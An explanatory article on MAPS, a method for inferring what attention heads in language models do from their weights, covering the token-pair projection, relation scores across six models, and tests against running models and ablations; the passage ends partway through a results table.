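# MAPS: inferring what attention heads do from their parameters

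## How an attention head becomes a table of token pairs

MAPS, short for Mapping Attention head ParameterS, is a method for finding out what the attention heads of a large language model do by reading their weights, instead of watching them at work on text. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, proposed it at Tel Aviv University, and Elhelo and Geva published the work in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. (It has nothing to do with the MAPS dataset of multicultural proverbs that Liu and colleagues released in 2023.)

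Researchers usually study a head by running the model on chosen prompts and recording what the head does. But a head can behave differently on different inputs, so prompts about one task reveal only the functions that task triggers. Finding all of a head's functions might require running the model over its whole training corpus, which takes a lot of compute and is impossible for outsiders when the developer has not released the data. The head's weights, however, are the same for every input.

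### Tokens, the residual stream and heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries in the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-2 models and about 130,000 in Llama-3.1. The embedding matrix E has one row per token, a vector of d numbers that represents the token when it enters the model. The unembedding matrix U has one column per token. Multiplying the model's final vector by U gives every token a score, and a higher score means the model assigns that token a higher probability of coming next.

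Between the two ends, each position has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Each layer has a set of attention heads that work in parallel and an MLP, a small neural network that processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions.

Most descriptions of attention stack the results of all the heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that this is the same as adding up a separate output from each head, so it makes sense to study one head at a time. They also split each head into two separable jobs. A head has query, key, value and output weight matrices. The query and key matrices only act together, as the product W_QK, and the value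 and output matrices act together as the product W_VO.

Write X for the residual stream at n positions, one row per position, and H for the number of heads in the layer. The head first computes attention weights:

A = softmax(X · W_QK · Xᵀ / √(d/H))

Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The entry of A in row i and column j is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. (In models that predict the next token, a mask sets the weights on later positions to zero.) The head's output is then:

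Y = A · X · W_VO

So W_QK determines where the head reads, and W_VO determines what it writes once it has read something.

### From W_VO to M

Suppose that the head gives all its attention to one position, and that the vector there is still the plain embedding of a token s. The head's output is then that embedding times W_VO. The output goes into the residual stream, and if nothing later interferes with it, the unembedding matrix converts it into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Doing this for all source tokens at once gives the token-pair table:

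M = E · W_VO · U

M has a row and a column for every token. The entry in row s and column t measures how strongly the head promotes t when it reads s. A strongly negative entry means that the head suppresses t when it reads s.

The following example uses two dimensions and four tokens. Let the embedding of "France" be (1, 0) and that of "Egypt" be (0, 1). Let W_VO have the rows (0, 2) and (1, 0). Let the unembedding of "Paris" be (0, 1) and that of "Cairo" be (1, 0). Multiplying France's embedding by W_VO gives the first row, (0, 2). The dot product of (0, 2) with Paris's unembedding is 0·0 + 2·1 = 2, and with Cairo's it is 0·1 + 2·0 = 0. Multiplying Egypt's embedding by W_VO gives the second row, (1, 0), whose dot product is 0 with Paris's unembedding and 1 with Cairo's.

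| Token read | Paris | Cairo |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 0 |
| Egypt | 0 | 1 |

Anyone who sees this table can say that the head maps countries to capitals, and no sentence about France has gone through the model.

In a real model, a head usually splits its attention among several tokens, so its output is a weighted sum of rows of M. If the head gives France a weight of 0.75 and Egypt 0.25, it adds 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 to the score of Paris and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 to that of Cairo.

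With 50,000 tokens, M has about 2.5 billion entries, as Elhage and colleagues noted, and with Llama-3.1's vocabulary it has around 17 billion. A single row can be computed without building the whole table, by multiplying one vector by two matrices. The entries can't all vary independently, because everything a head writes passes through a bottleneck, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so every row of M is a mixture of the same 64 or 128 patterns.

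### Earlier uses of the table

Elhage and colleagues studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. The heads in their one-layer model mostly copied, which means that attending to a token raised that token's own score. Ten of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree, as measured by a summary statistic based on eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues said they had no settled way to summarise such large tables, and they mostly searched them for large entries.

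In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to all the weights of full pretrained models, including the MLPs. For the attention heads of GPT-2 medium, they multiplied W_VO on both sides by the embedding matrix. This is equivalent to using U on the output side, because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Where a model has two different matrices, Elhelo and Geva follow Elhage and colleagues and put U on the output side. Dar and colleagues then listed the 50 highest-scoring token pairs for a few hand-picked heads out of the model's 384, and saw heads devoted to gender, geography, spelling and parts of words. The lists are suggestive, but they don't show what the other 380 or so heads do.

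In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used the same projection to check a hypothesis they had already formed. They were tracing the circuit GPT-2 small uses to work out who is on the receiving end of an action. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then stops at "John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". By intervening on the running model, they found three heads that seemed to copy names to the output. To confirm this, they multiplied each name's vector by the head's value-output matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, and counted how often the name was among the top five tokens. All three heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

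In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) searched every head of many models for one operation, stepping forward in an ordered sequence (Monday to Tuesday, January to February). For each token tested, they checked whether the head's table scored the next item above all others in the same sequence, such as "Tuesday" above the other days of the week for "Monday". They counted a head as a successor head if it did this for more than half of the tokens, and found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

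The table therefore predates MAPS, but Elhelo and Geva made it the main tool for studying any head and any operation that token pairs can express. They applied it to 20 operations in six models. Given an operation, MAPS scores every head by how often the right target ranks near the top of the source token's row. Given only a head, it finds the tokens on which W_VO acts most strongly and inspects their rows.

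### The first MLP

Elhelo and Geva describe MAPS as needing no training and no inference, that is, no running of the model. That needs a qualification. For every model except Llama-3.1 70B, they did not start from the raw embeddings. They first passed each embedding through the model's first MLP, together with the layer normalisation (a rescaling step) that precedes it, and used the result in place of E:

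M = MLP₁(norm(E)) · W_VO · U

Gould and colleagues had done much the same, and Wang and colleagues had taken their name vectors from the residual stream after the first MLP. This layer may have a special role, because GPT-2 small still did well at Wang and colleagues' task when they disabled any single MLP except the first. If the first MLP converts each token into the form that later heads use, a table built from raw embeddings describes how a head responds to inputs it never receives in practice. Elhelo and Geva did not apply the MLP for heads in the first layer, which run before it.

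They also left it out for all of Llama-3.1 70B because they saw better results without it, but they don't explain the difference. The starting point of the table is therefore partly an empirical choice for each model, and someone applying MAPS to a new model would have to try both versions.

This calculation passes each vocabulary item through one small network, once for the whole model, with no surrounding text and no attention. That isn't running the model in the ordinary sense, but it does include a non-linear part of the model's forward pass, so M is no longer a plain product of weight matrices.

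### What the table leaves out

The largest omission from M is W_QK. M shows what the head does if it reads "France", but not whether it ever reads it. A head could have a perfect country-to-capital table but attend only to commas. M also leaves out the token at the position doing the reading. Elhage and colleagues show why this matters with a head that reads "keep" and raises "mind" after "in" (keep in mind) and "bay" after "at" (keep at bay). This head must also raise "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at", because what it writes depends only on the token it reads. M records all of this as one row with high scores for both "mind" and "bay". Context can also change a head's behaviour in other ways, which have to be tested on the running model.

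M also leaves out the bias terms, the constants that some models add after multiplying by the value and output matrices. Since attention weights sum to one, these constants add the same vector to the head's output whichever tokens it attends to. Including them would add the same set of numbers to every row of M, which could change the top-scoring tokens in a row. Elhelo and Geva leave this for future work, and take the strong correlation between their scores and the heads' actual outputs as a sign that the omission is tolerable.

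Pairs of single tokens cannot express some operations. Elhelo and Geva give idioms and positional features as examples. If a head always copies the previous token, M may show that the head copies, but not which position it copies from, because token pairs don't record position.

Interpreting M as the head's function depends on two assumptions that could fail. The first is that the vector the head reads at "France" still resembles the embedding of "France" (or its first-MLP version), even forty layers in. The second is that U can decode the head's output, although the model itself applies U only after the last layer. Both assumptions are reasonable because layers add to the residual stream and do not replace it. Dar and colleagues offer some direct evidence. They ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews and compared the top 100 tokens of each residual-stream vector with the top tokens of the most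 active weight vectors in the same layer. The overlap was larger than with randomly chosen residual-stream vectors, though they claim a match only "to some extent".

Elhage and colleagues, however, found that in larger models the embeddings and unembeddings occupy a fairly small part of the residual stream, which leaves most of its dimensions free for layers to pass other kinds of information to each other. If a head writes into those dimensions for a later head to read, its table will look like noise even if the head's function is orderly.

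In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this assumption of "basis alignment" the primary limitation of vocabulary projection, the general name for reading a model's internals as scores over tokens. They say it often holds for the residual stream, but may hold less well for components inside the attention and MLP blocks, or in models whose representations rotate a good deal from layer to layer. They advise treating the results as an approximation of what the final layer could decode linearly. For MAPS, the assumption is probably safer on the output side, since W_VO writes directly into the residual stream. MAPS is weakest in the early layers, where Elhelo and Geva found fewer recognisable functions. They suggest that those layers may compute general-purpose features that don't yet correspond to output tokens.

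### Reading W_QK from weights

One can build a similar table for W_QK by multiplying it on both sides by the embeddings, as Dar and colleagues did for a few heads. Ignoring position, the table is nearly exact in the first layer, because heads there read the embeddings directly. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis that used the first-layer W_QK matrices of GPT-2 small to explain, without running the model, how it joins word pieces back into words. In later layers, a head's attention depends on what earlier heads have added at both positions, which a table built only from token embeddings doesn't capture.

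Work from 2026 mostly approaches the problem by decomposing W_QK. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, use singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into pairs of directions, one for the attending position and one for the position it attends to. In a toy model whose features they could observe, the directions lined up with the features that the head had learned to match. They could not observe the features in GPT-2 and Pythia directly, so they tested whether a few direction pairs account for most of a head's attention, as they should if the alignment holds. One to four pairs were typically enough in the Pythia heads they examined, but they had to run prompts to measure this. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, decompose W_QK and W_VO together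 and use an automatic procedure to describe the resulting directions in words.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) moves furthest from analysing heads one at a time. It splits all the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple subcomponents, with a training process that needs data and many runs of the model. One pair of query and key subcomponents detects "it" followed by a form of "to be", a kind of function that M cannot represent. The paper also finds that subcomponents in attention layers typically span several heads. If this holds in larger models, some operations will be hard to see in any one head's table, because no single head carries them out.

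## Scoring heads for a chosen operation

A head's table has billions of entries, too many to read through, so Elhelo and Geva start with an operation they want to look for. They write it as a list of token pairs, which they call a relation, and count how many of the pairs the head's table reproduces. The relation "country to capital", for example, consists of pairs such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo).

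### The relation score

Let D_R be the list of pairs for a relation R, and let m_s be the row of M that belongs to the source token s. Let topk(m_s) be the k tokens with the highest scores in that row. The relation score is the share of pairs whose target is among those k tokens:

φ_R(M) = |{(s, t) ∈ D_R : t ∈ topk(m_s)}| / |D_R|

To test the pair (France, Paris) with k = 10, one computes the row for "France", sorts its roughly 50,000 entries, and checks whether "Paris" is in the top ten. A head that passes this test for 16 of 32 countries has a relation score of 0.5.

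Elhelo and Geva look for suppression by replacing m_s with −m_s. This reverses the order of the row, so a pair counts if its target is among the k lowest-scoring tokens. They compute both scores for every head and every relation.

The score depends only on ranks, so it can be used to compare heads whose weights differ greatly in size. For the same reason, a head can get a perfect score while adding very little to the residual stream.

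The score also doesn't account for what the head promotes for other source tokens. This matters when a relation has few distinct targets. In "noun to pronoun", nearly every target is "she", "he", "it" or "they". A head that promoted these four words for every source token would score close to 1 without matching nouns to pronouns. "Country to capital" doesn't have this problem, because every country has a different target.

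### Relations and models

Elhelo and Geva chose 20 relations in four categories:

| Category | Relations |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic | copying, name copying, word to first letter, word to last letter, year to following year |
| Knowledge | country to capital, country to language, object to superclass (tiger, animal), product to company (Xbox, Microsoft), work to location (chef, kitchen) |
| Linguistic | adjective to comparative, adjective to superlative, noun to pronoun, verb to past tense, word to antonym, word to compound (wall, wallpaper), word to homophone (sea, see), word to synonym |
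| Translation | English to French, English to Spanish |

The country pairs come from Wikidata, and the words for copying are a random sample from the 10,000 most frequent English words. Nine relations, including verb to past tense, build on datasets that Hernandez and colleagues published in 2024. Elhelo and Geva generated many of the remaining pairs with ChatGPT and checked them by hand.

They then ran every pair through each model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. They put a space before each word, because more words are single tokens in that form, and removed any pair in which either word was still split into several tokens. If 30 or fewer pairs were left, they dropped the relation for that model.

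As a result, no model has scores for all 20 relations. The two Llama-3.1 models have 19, GPT-2 xl and Phi-2 have 18, and the Pythia models have 15. Only the Llama-3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary, kept enough pairs for translation, but they lost "year to following year" because too few years are single tokens in their vocabulary. The filter also favours common words, so the scores describe how a head treats the better-known countries, verbs and names.

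The six models are GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia (6.9B and 12B) and two of Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B). They came out between 2019 and 2024 and range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

### The choice of k and the 15% threshold

For most relations, k is 10 in GPT-2 xl, Phi-2 and Pythia, and 25 in Llama-3.1. Elhelo and Geva use a larger k for Llama-3.1 because its vocabulary has more ways of writing the same word. They list five tokens for "water" in GPT-2's vocabulary and 13 in Llama-3.1's, including German, French and Spanish ones. A head that promotes every version of a word could easily rank the one version in the dataset below the top ten. Relative to vocabulary size, the two values of k are almost the same, at about one token in 5,000 (10 out of 50,000 and 25 out of 130,000).

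They wanted to measure copying more strictly, so for copying and name copying k is only 1, or 3 in Llama-3.1.

A head counts as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15%. This threshold is low: the Pythia models have 32 country-capital pairs, so a head counts as a "country to capital" head if it ranks the correct capital in its top ten tokens for just five countries. But five is far more than chance would produce. If a head ranked tokens at random, each capital would have about a one in 5,000 chance of being in the top ten.

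### A check with random matrices

Real tables, however, differ from random rankings because related words tend to have similar embeddings. With a threshold this low, a head might pass because of that similarity rather than its own weights. To check this, Elhelo and Geva scored random matrices in exactly the same way as the heads. For each layer, they drew as many matrices as the layer has heads, with entries from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation matched the layer's real W_VO matrices.

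In five of the six models, no random matrix reached 15% on any relation. In GPT-2 xl, five random matrices did, compared with 250 of the model's 1,200 trained heads. So high scores must come partly from the trained weights, not from the embeddings alone. Elhelo and Geva note that this check would also have justified a lower threshold, but they wanted a relation head to cover a substantial share of the pairs.

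The random matrices have full rank because their entries are independent, whereas the bottleneck in a real head keeps the rank of W_VO low. In GPT-2 xl, W_VO is a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix with a rank of at most 64. Low rank makes chance resemblances between rows larger, so accidental passes might be more common in real heads than in the random matrices. They are unlikely to be common enough to explain 250 heads, but random matrices of rank 64 would have been a closer control. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* uses a similar control for a different purpose, comparing the overlap between heads with the overlap between random subspaces.

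A random matrix also can't show how a head that only copies would score. Such a head promotes the token it reads and probably tokens with similar embeddings, which may include "bigger" for "big" and "1959" for "1958". With k = 10, the head could score well on comparatives or following years just by copying. One could test for this by scoring the identity matrix, which leaves every embedding unchanged.

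### Which heads pass, and where they are

The table below gives the number of heads that reach the threshold for some of the relations. A head that reaches the threshold for several relations is counted in each of their rows, and a dash means the model has no dataset for that relation.

| Relation | GPT-2 xl | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B | Phi-2 | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
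| Name copying | 71 | 27 | 23 | 25 | 3 | 14 |
| Country to capital | 60 | 26 | 31 | 17 | 5 | 26 |
| Adjective to comparative | 45 | 27 | 28 | 47 | 8 | 25 |
| Year to following year | 47 | 14 | 22 | 16 | – | – |
| Word to first letter | 4 | 13 | 13 | 5 | 15 | 19 |
| Word to last letter | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Word to homophone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| English to Spanish | – | – | – | – | 3 | 10 |
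| All heads in the model | 1,200 | 1,024 | 1,440 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 5,120 |

A model with few heads for an operation may still perform it well. Llama-3.1 8B has five country-to-capital heads and GPT-2 xl has 60, yet the two models are about equally good at naming capitals when prompted. Llama-3.1 8B may do more of this in its MLPs, or in heads whose operation the table doesn't capture.

Between 20% and 36% of the relation heads in each model suppress the targets of at least one relation. For example, one head in Pythia 12B has a suppression score of 1.00 for name copying with k = 1, which means that each of the 113 names in the dataset has the lowest score of the about 50,000 tokens in its own row.

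In all six models, the relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers. This fits Elhelo and Geva's suggestion that early layers do not yet work with output tokens. But the maps alone can't confirm it, because a head would also score low if the table misrepresented what the head does.

**Similar top scores.** Elhelo and Geva also compared the highest score that any head in a model reaches for a given relation. They found these scores similar across models, and take this as support for the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks learn similar features and circuits. Their full results are more mixed:

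| Highest score of any head | GPT-2 xl | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Name copying | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Word to antonym | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Object to superclass | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Word to first letter | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

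Most of these relations appear in every model, which is the better-supported part of the claim. The best head's performance on them varies a good deal, and some of this variation may come from differences in the datasets and values of k.

Within a model, heads' scores for one relation vary widely, with no small group of high-scoring heads clearly separated from the rest. Elhelo and Geva note that this matters for editing a model's knowledge by changing a few components, since many heads may carry the same association to different degrees. The spread also makes the head counts depend heavily on the score threshold.

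The Llama-3.1 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value weights and differ only in their query and output weights. Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group often either implement the same relations or have opposite effects, with one head promoting what another suppresses. The shared value weights probably explain this, because grouped heads extract the same information from a token and differ only in what they write. If two heads write in opposite directions, one promotes the target and the other suppresses it.

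**Heads with several functions.** Many relation heads pass the test for relations from more than one category. These make up 38% of relation heads in GPT-2 xl, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. Elhelo and Geva take this to suggest that heads in smaller models tend to have more functions. Llama-3.1 8B is an exception, since its share is also 11% even though it is similar in size to Pythia 6.9B. They suggest grouped-query attention as the reason. If they are right, it could also partly explain the low share in the 70B model. The evidence for an effect of size would then rest on GPT-2 xl, Phi-2 and the Pythia models, which differ in much more than size.

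### Heads that earlier work had identified

Researchers had already worked out the functions of some heads in smaller GPT-2 models, so Elhelo and Geva checked whether MAPS would recover them. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues had found three "name mover" heads that copy names, two negative name movers that suppress them, and backup heads that take over when the name movers are disabled. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had identified "mover" heads, which copy names or colours, and "capital" heads, which help the model name a country's capital.

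Elhelo and Geva report in their main text that MAPS identified all the name mover, negative name mover, mover and capital heads. According to their appendix, however, MAPS missed one backup name mover and one backup negative name mover in GPT-2 small, and they left out five GPT-2 medium heads that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had labelled as movers in a figure, because they could find no explanation for the label.

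The result for the name movers is also not fully independent of earlier work. Wang and colleagues had used much the same table to confirm that these heads copy names, as Elhelo and Geva acknowledge, so a method based on the table was almost certain to find them.

The more interesting result is the number of heads that earlier work had not identified, but the paper gives two different figures for GPT-2 small. The main text reports 25 new heads with similar operations. The appendix lists 21 additional name-copying heads, but Wang and colleagues had already classified six of them as backups, so only 15 are new. The larger figure may include heads that suppress names, but Elhelo and Geva do not explain the difference. The numbers agree for GPT-2 medium, where 31 additional name-copying heads and 15 additional capital heads make up the 46 in the main text.

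These extra heads are not necessarily errors. Wang and colleagues studied one task, and a head that can copy names may play no part in it because it attends to something else. When Elhelo and Geva forced the extra heads in GPT-2 small to attend to a name, the heads tended to copy it.

All the known heads also passed the test for other relations. Many of the mover heads in GPT-2 medium, for example, passed for copying, country to capital, country to language and year to following year. They may really have all these functions. But a head that copies each input token along with that token's nearest neighbours would give roughly the same results, and the relation score can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

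### Is a head the right unit?

MAPS scores each head separately, which makes most sense if each operation is carried out by particular heads. There is evidence that an operation can use only part of a head or be spread across several.

A head is too large a unit of analysis if it contains several mechanisms. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the matrices of heads into singular directions and finds that different directions within one head have different functions. This is only a mild problem for MAPS, because one table can hold many relations and Elhelo and Geva score each separately. They learn that a head has several functions, but not which part of its weights is responsible for each.

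It is a bigger problem if several heads share an operation, and the subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues found in their 67-million-parameter model suggest that this happens. Most of these subcomponents have weights in all six heads of their layer, but Bushnaq and colleagues call this only weak evidence of shared computation, since a weight can be present without mattering. They have stronger evidence for one behaviour, attending to the tokens just before the current one. When they removed a single query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly.

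That experiment concerns where heads attend, which depends on W_QK, while MAPS examines W_VO. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the value-output matrices of the heads involved and found little overlap in what the heads read and write, though they describe this result as weak. If it is right, heads can share a rule for where to attend while each carries different information, and a separate table for each head would still be meaningful.

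The model is also much smaller, with 24 heads in total, while GPT-2 xl has 1,200 and Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120. Bushnaq and colleagues have yet to scale their method to larger models, and models with many more heads may not divide their work in the same way. Shared computation also wouldn't make a high relation score wrong, since the score describes the head's own weights. It would mainly make scores below 15% harder to interpret.

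*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from somewhat larger models. The researchers trained a replacement for each attention layer, made of thousands of simple heads that each write in a single direction, with only a few active at a time. They then traced each simple head back to the original heads whose behavior it reproduces. In Pythia-160M, about half of the simple heads come mainly from one original head, a quarter come from two, and the rest come from three or more. (In the main text, they put the share that spans several heads at only about 25% and don't explain the discrepancy.) One simple head, which predicts "you" where the earlier text suggests a repetition, draws almost equally on two original heads. The researchers also trained replacements for Llama-3.1 8B, one of the models Elhelo and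 Geva studied, but they don't give this breakdown for it.

The word "implements" also needs care because a head can matter for a task without carrying out the operation that defines it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that matter for tasks such as arithmetic with clock times. One head in Qwen2.5-7B seemed an ideal candidate, because restoring its normal activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from disabling it. But when Quirke copied its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the model did not switch to addition. The answer to the addition problem became more likely, but its probability rose slightly more when the copied activity came from another subtraction prompt. The head seemed to carry general information about the prompt rather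 than the instruction to add. Quirke ran the full test on only about half of the combinations of model and task, and did not look at weights. A relation score of 15% is also limited evidence that a head implements an operation, since it shows only which tokens the head would promote if it read a given word.

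## Testing the scores against the running model

A relation score is computed from weights alone, so it is a prediction of what the head will do when the model runs. Elhelo and Geva tested these predictions by comparing each head's relation score with the head's output while the model processed short prompts, and by switching off high-scoring heads to see whether the model could still perform the operation. They give results for every model except Phi-2.

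### The dynamic score

For the comparison, they put each source word into four templates. With "France", the prompts are "This is a document about France", "No France means no", "The story of France contains" and "When I think about France I think about". They used templates instead of the bare word because heads often give much of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is.

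At the source word s, each head writes a vector y_s into the residual stream. Multiplying y_s by the unembedding matrix U gives one score per token. The dynamic score is the share of pairs whose target is among the k highest-scoring tokens:

φ*_R(h) = |{(s, t) ∈ D_R : t ∈ topk(y_s · U)}| / |D_R|

This is the relation score computed with the head's actual output instead of a row of M, using the same values of k.

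Elhelo and Geva measured the dynamic score under two conditions. In the "without context" condition, they forced the head to attend only to the source word. The rest of the model ran normally, so the vector at that position already contained whatever earlier layers had added. M relies on the assumption that this vector still resembles the token's embedding (or its first-MLP version), and this condition comes close to testing that assumption alone. In the "with context" condition, the head could also attend to any earlier word in the prompt.

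They then calculated the correlation between static and dynamic scores across all heads of a model. The table gives some of the results, first without context and then with it.

| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B | GPT-2 xl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.93, 0.88 | 0.95, 0.91 | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.98, 0.88 |
| Word to antonym | 0.90, 0.86 | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.93, 0.87 | 0.92, 0.85 | 0.96, 0.85 |
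| Name copying | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.89 | 0.94, 0.62 | 0.86, 0.57 | 0.97, 0.70 |
| Copying | 0.76, 0.73 | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.88, 0.45 | 0.89, 0.60 | 0.95, 0.65 |
| Work to location | 0.44, 0.45 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.76, 0.68 | 0.75, 0.64 | 0.88, 0.73 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67, 0.36 | 0.66, 0.39 | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.36, 0.17 | 0.61, 0.20 |

In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation without context is between 0.71 and 0.95 for 16 of the 19 relations. The exceptions are word to last letter (0.67), product to company (0.46) and work to location (0.44). Adding context changes the correlation little for most relations, but lowers it from 0.67 to 0.36 for word to last letter.

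The drops are often larger in Pythia and GPT-2 xl, especially for copying, where the correlation falls from 0.88 to 0.45 in Pythia 6.9B. Elhelo and Geva suggest that some heads switch operations depending on context. But the dynamic score only checks for "France", so it counts a miss when a copying head attends to "about" instead, even though the head is still copying. The strict choice of k may add to the problem. With k = 1, as in Pythia and GPT-2 xl, only one word can count when a head splits its attention between two and copies both. In the Llama-3.1 models, where k is 3, the copying correlations barely fall.

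Some of the low correlations are for relations that hardly any head implements. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best work-to-location head scores 0.10, which is about five of the 48 pairs. When nearly every head scores zero, the correlation depends on a few heads that get a few pairs right. But this doesn't explain every weak result. Llama-3.1 70B has 12 noun-to-pronoun heads, the best of which scores 0.33, yet the correlation is 0.57 without context and 0.41 with it.

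The results for suppression are similar but vary more. For name suppression in Pythia 12B, the correlation is 0.99 without context and 0.72 with it. For suppressing capitals in the same model, the correlations are only 0.63 and 0.62, although one head has a suppression score of 0.56.

All the correlations are statistically significant, but with over a thousand heads per model, even very weak correlations can be significant. One in GPT-2 xl is only 0.04 (for suppressing homophones, with context). A high correlation also doesn't mean that the two scores are equal. The correlation would be perfect even if every head's dynamic score were half its static score.

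### The shared projection

The static and dynamic scores both use U to turn a head's output into token scores. If U decodes the output of a middle layer wrongly, both scores will be wrong in the same way and still agree.

If a head writes capital cities in a form that only a later head can use, both scores will be near zero, and the head will count as a case of agreement. The opposite error can occur when a head's output decodes as "Paris" but later layers cancel it or don't use it.

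So the correlations are good evidence about what heads read, but not evidence that U can decode what they write.

### Head 8.11 and the effect of context

Head 8.11 of GPT-2 small (layer 8, head 11) is one of the name-copying heads that MAPS found and earlier work had not classified. Its static score for name copying is 0.88, but its dynamic score is 0.23 on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name. When Elhelo and Geva used a prompt with two examples, John and Donna, each repeated after an arrow, followed by a new name and another arrow, the dynamic score rose to 0.92.

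The weights are the same in both cases. Elhelo and Geva attribute the difference to how much attention the head gives to the name, which can change with context and which M does not include. Consistent with this, the static and dynamic scores of the newly found name-copying heads had a correlation of 0.94 when attention was restricted to the name. A static score is therefore best understood as a measure of what a head can do, and whether the head does it depends on context.

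This matters more for some heads than for others. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their attention departs from what one would predict without knowing the context. The name movers that Wang and colleagues identified rank high. Several heads that detect repeated tokens rank near the bottom, because they always attend to their own position. One could predict fairly well where heads of that kind read, but a table of what name movers write leaves out much of what determines their behaviour.

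Forcing a head's attention can also reveal abilities that the head doesn't normally use. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), researchers fixed a head's attention to a chosen related token at 0.99 in models used for translation. For some heads, this made the model more accurate, and a few heads helped with several kinds of relation between tokens.

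In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use weights to study the features of transcoders, which are trained replacements for MLP layers. They use the weights to propose tokens that might activate a feature, then run the model and keep only the tokens that activate it. They added this check because connections that look strong in the weights don't always hold across contexts. MAPS has no equivalent step, so anyone who wants to know what a head does on a particular task still has to run the model on that task.

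### Words made of several tokens

The relation scores cover only single-token words. When a word has several tokens, the model has to combine them before a head can process them as one word, and the resulting vector doesn't correspond to any row of M.

To find out whether the scores also apply to multi-token words, Elhelo and Geva collected new pairs with multi-token source words for 11 relations. They repeated the correlation test in GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models, using only the template "This is a document about". The static scores still came from single-token words, so they were testing, for example, whether heads that map single-token countries to their capitals do the same for countries whose names have several tokens.

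In 53 of the 64 combinations of model and relation, counting the conditions with and without context separately, the correlation for multi-token words is higher than the one for single-token words or within 0.05 of it. For country to capital in Pythia 12B, for example, it is 0.93 without context and 0.87 with it, compared with 0.94 and 0.85 for single-token words. In the other 11 combinations, the correlation is lower but stays at 0.63 or above. The largest drop is from 0.95 to 0.82, for year to following year in GPT-2 xl.

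A result can count as similar even if both correlations are low. Name copying in Pythia 12B, with context, goes from 0.38 to 0.33 and is among the 53 similar results. In such cases, only a weak relationship carries over. The results for capitals, languages and superclasses are more convincing because both correlations are at least 0.80 in all three models.

### Removing the heads

In the ablation test, Elhelo and Geva judged the heads by the model's answers, which avoids the problem of the shared projection. They wrote task prompts for 13 relations, such as "The capital of France is", and dropped a relation for any model that got fewer than 10% of the answers right to begin with. They then ranked the heads by relation score and set the outputs of the top-scoring ones to zero, adding more heads until they reached one of three limits:

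- no heads with a score above zero were left
- they had removed 150 heads (250 in Llama-3.1 70B)
- the model's accuracy had fallen to zero

The test zeroed each head only at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. A head could still write to earlier positions, for example by adding information about France at the word "France". The test therefore measures how much the model depends on what these heads write at the last position.

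For comparison, the researchers removed the same number of other heads, chosen at random, five times to see how much damage any removal of that size would cause. They also tested the model on up to five control tasks with the relation heads removed, to see whether the damage was specific to the relation.

The table below shows some of the results, along with the number of heads that pass the 15% threshold for the relation.

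| Model and relation | Heads above 15% | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Top-scoring heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
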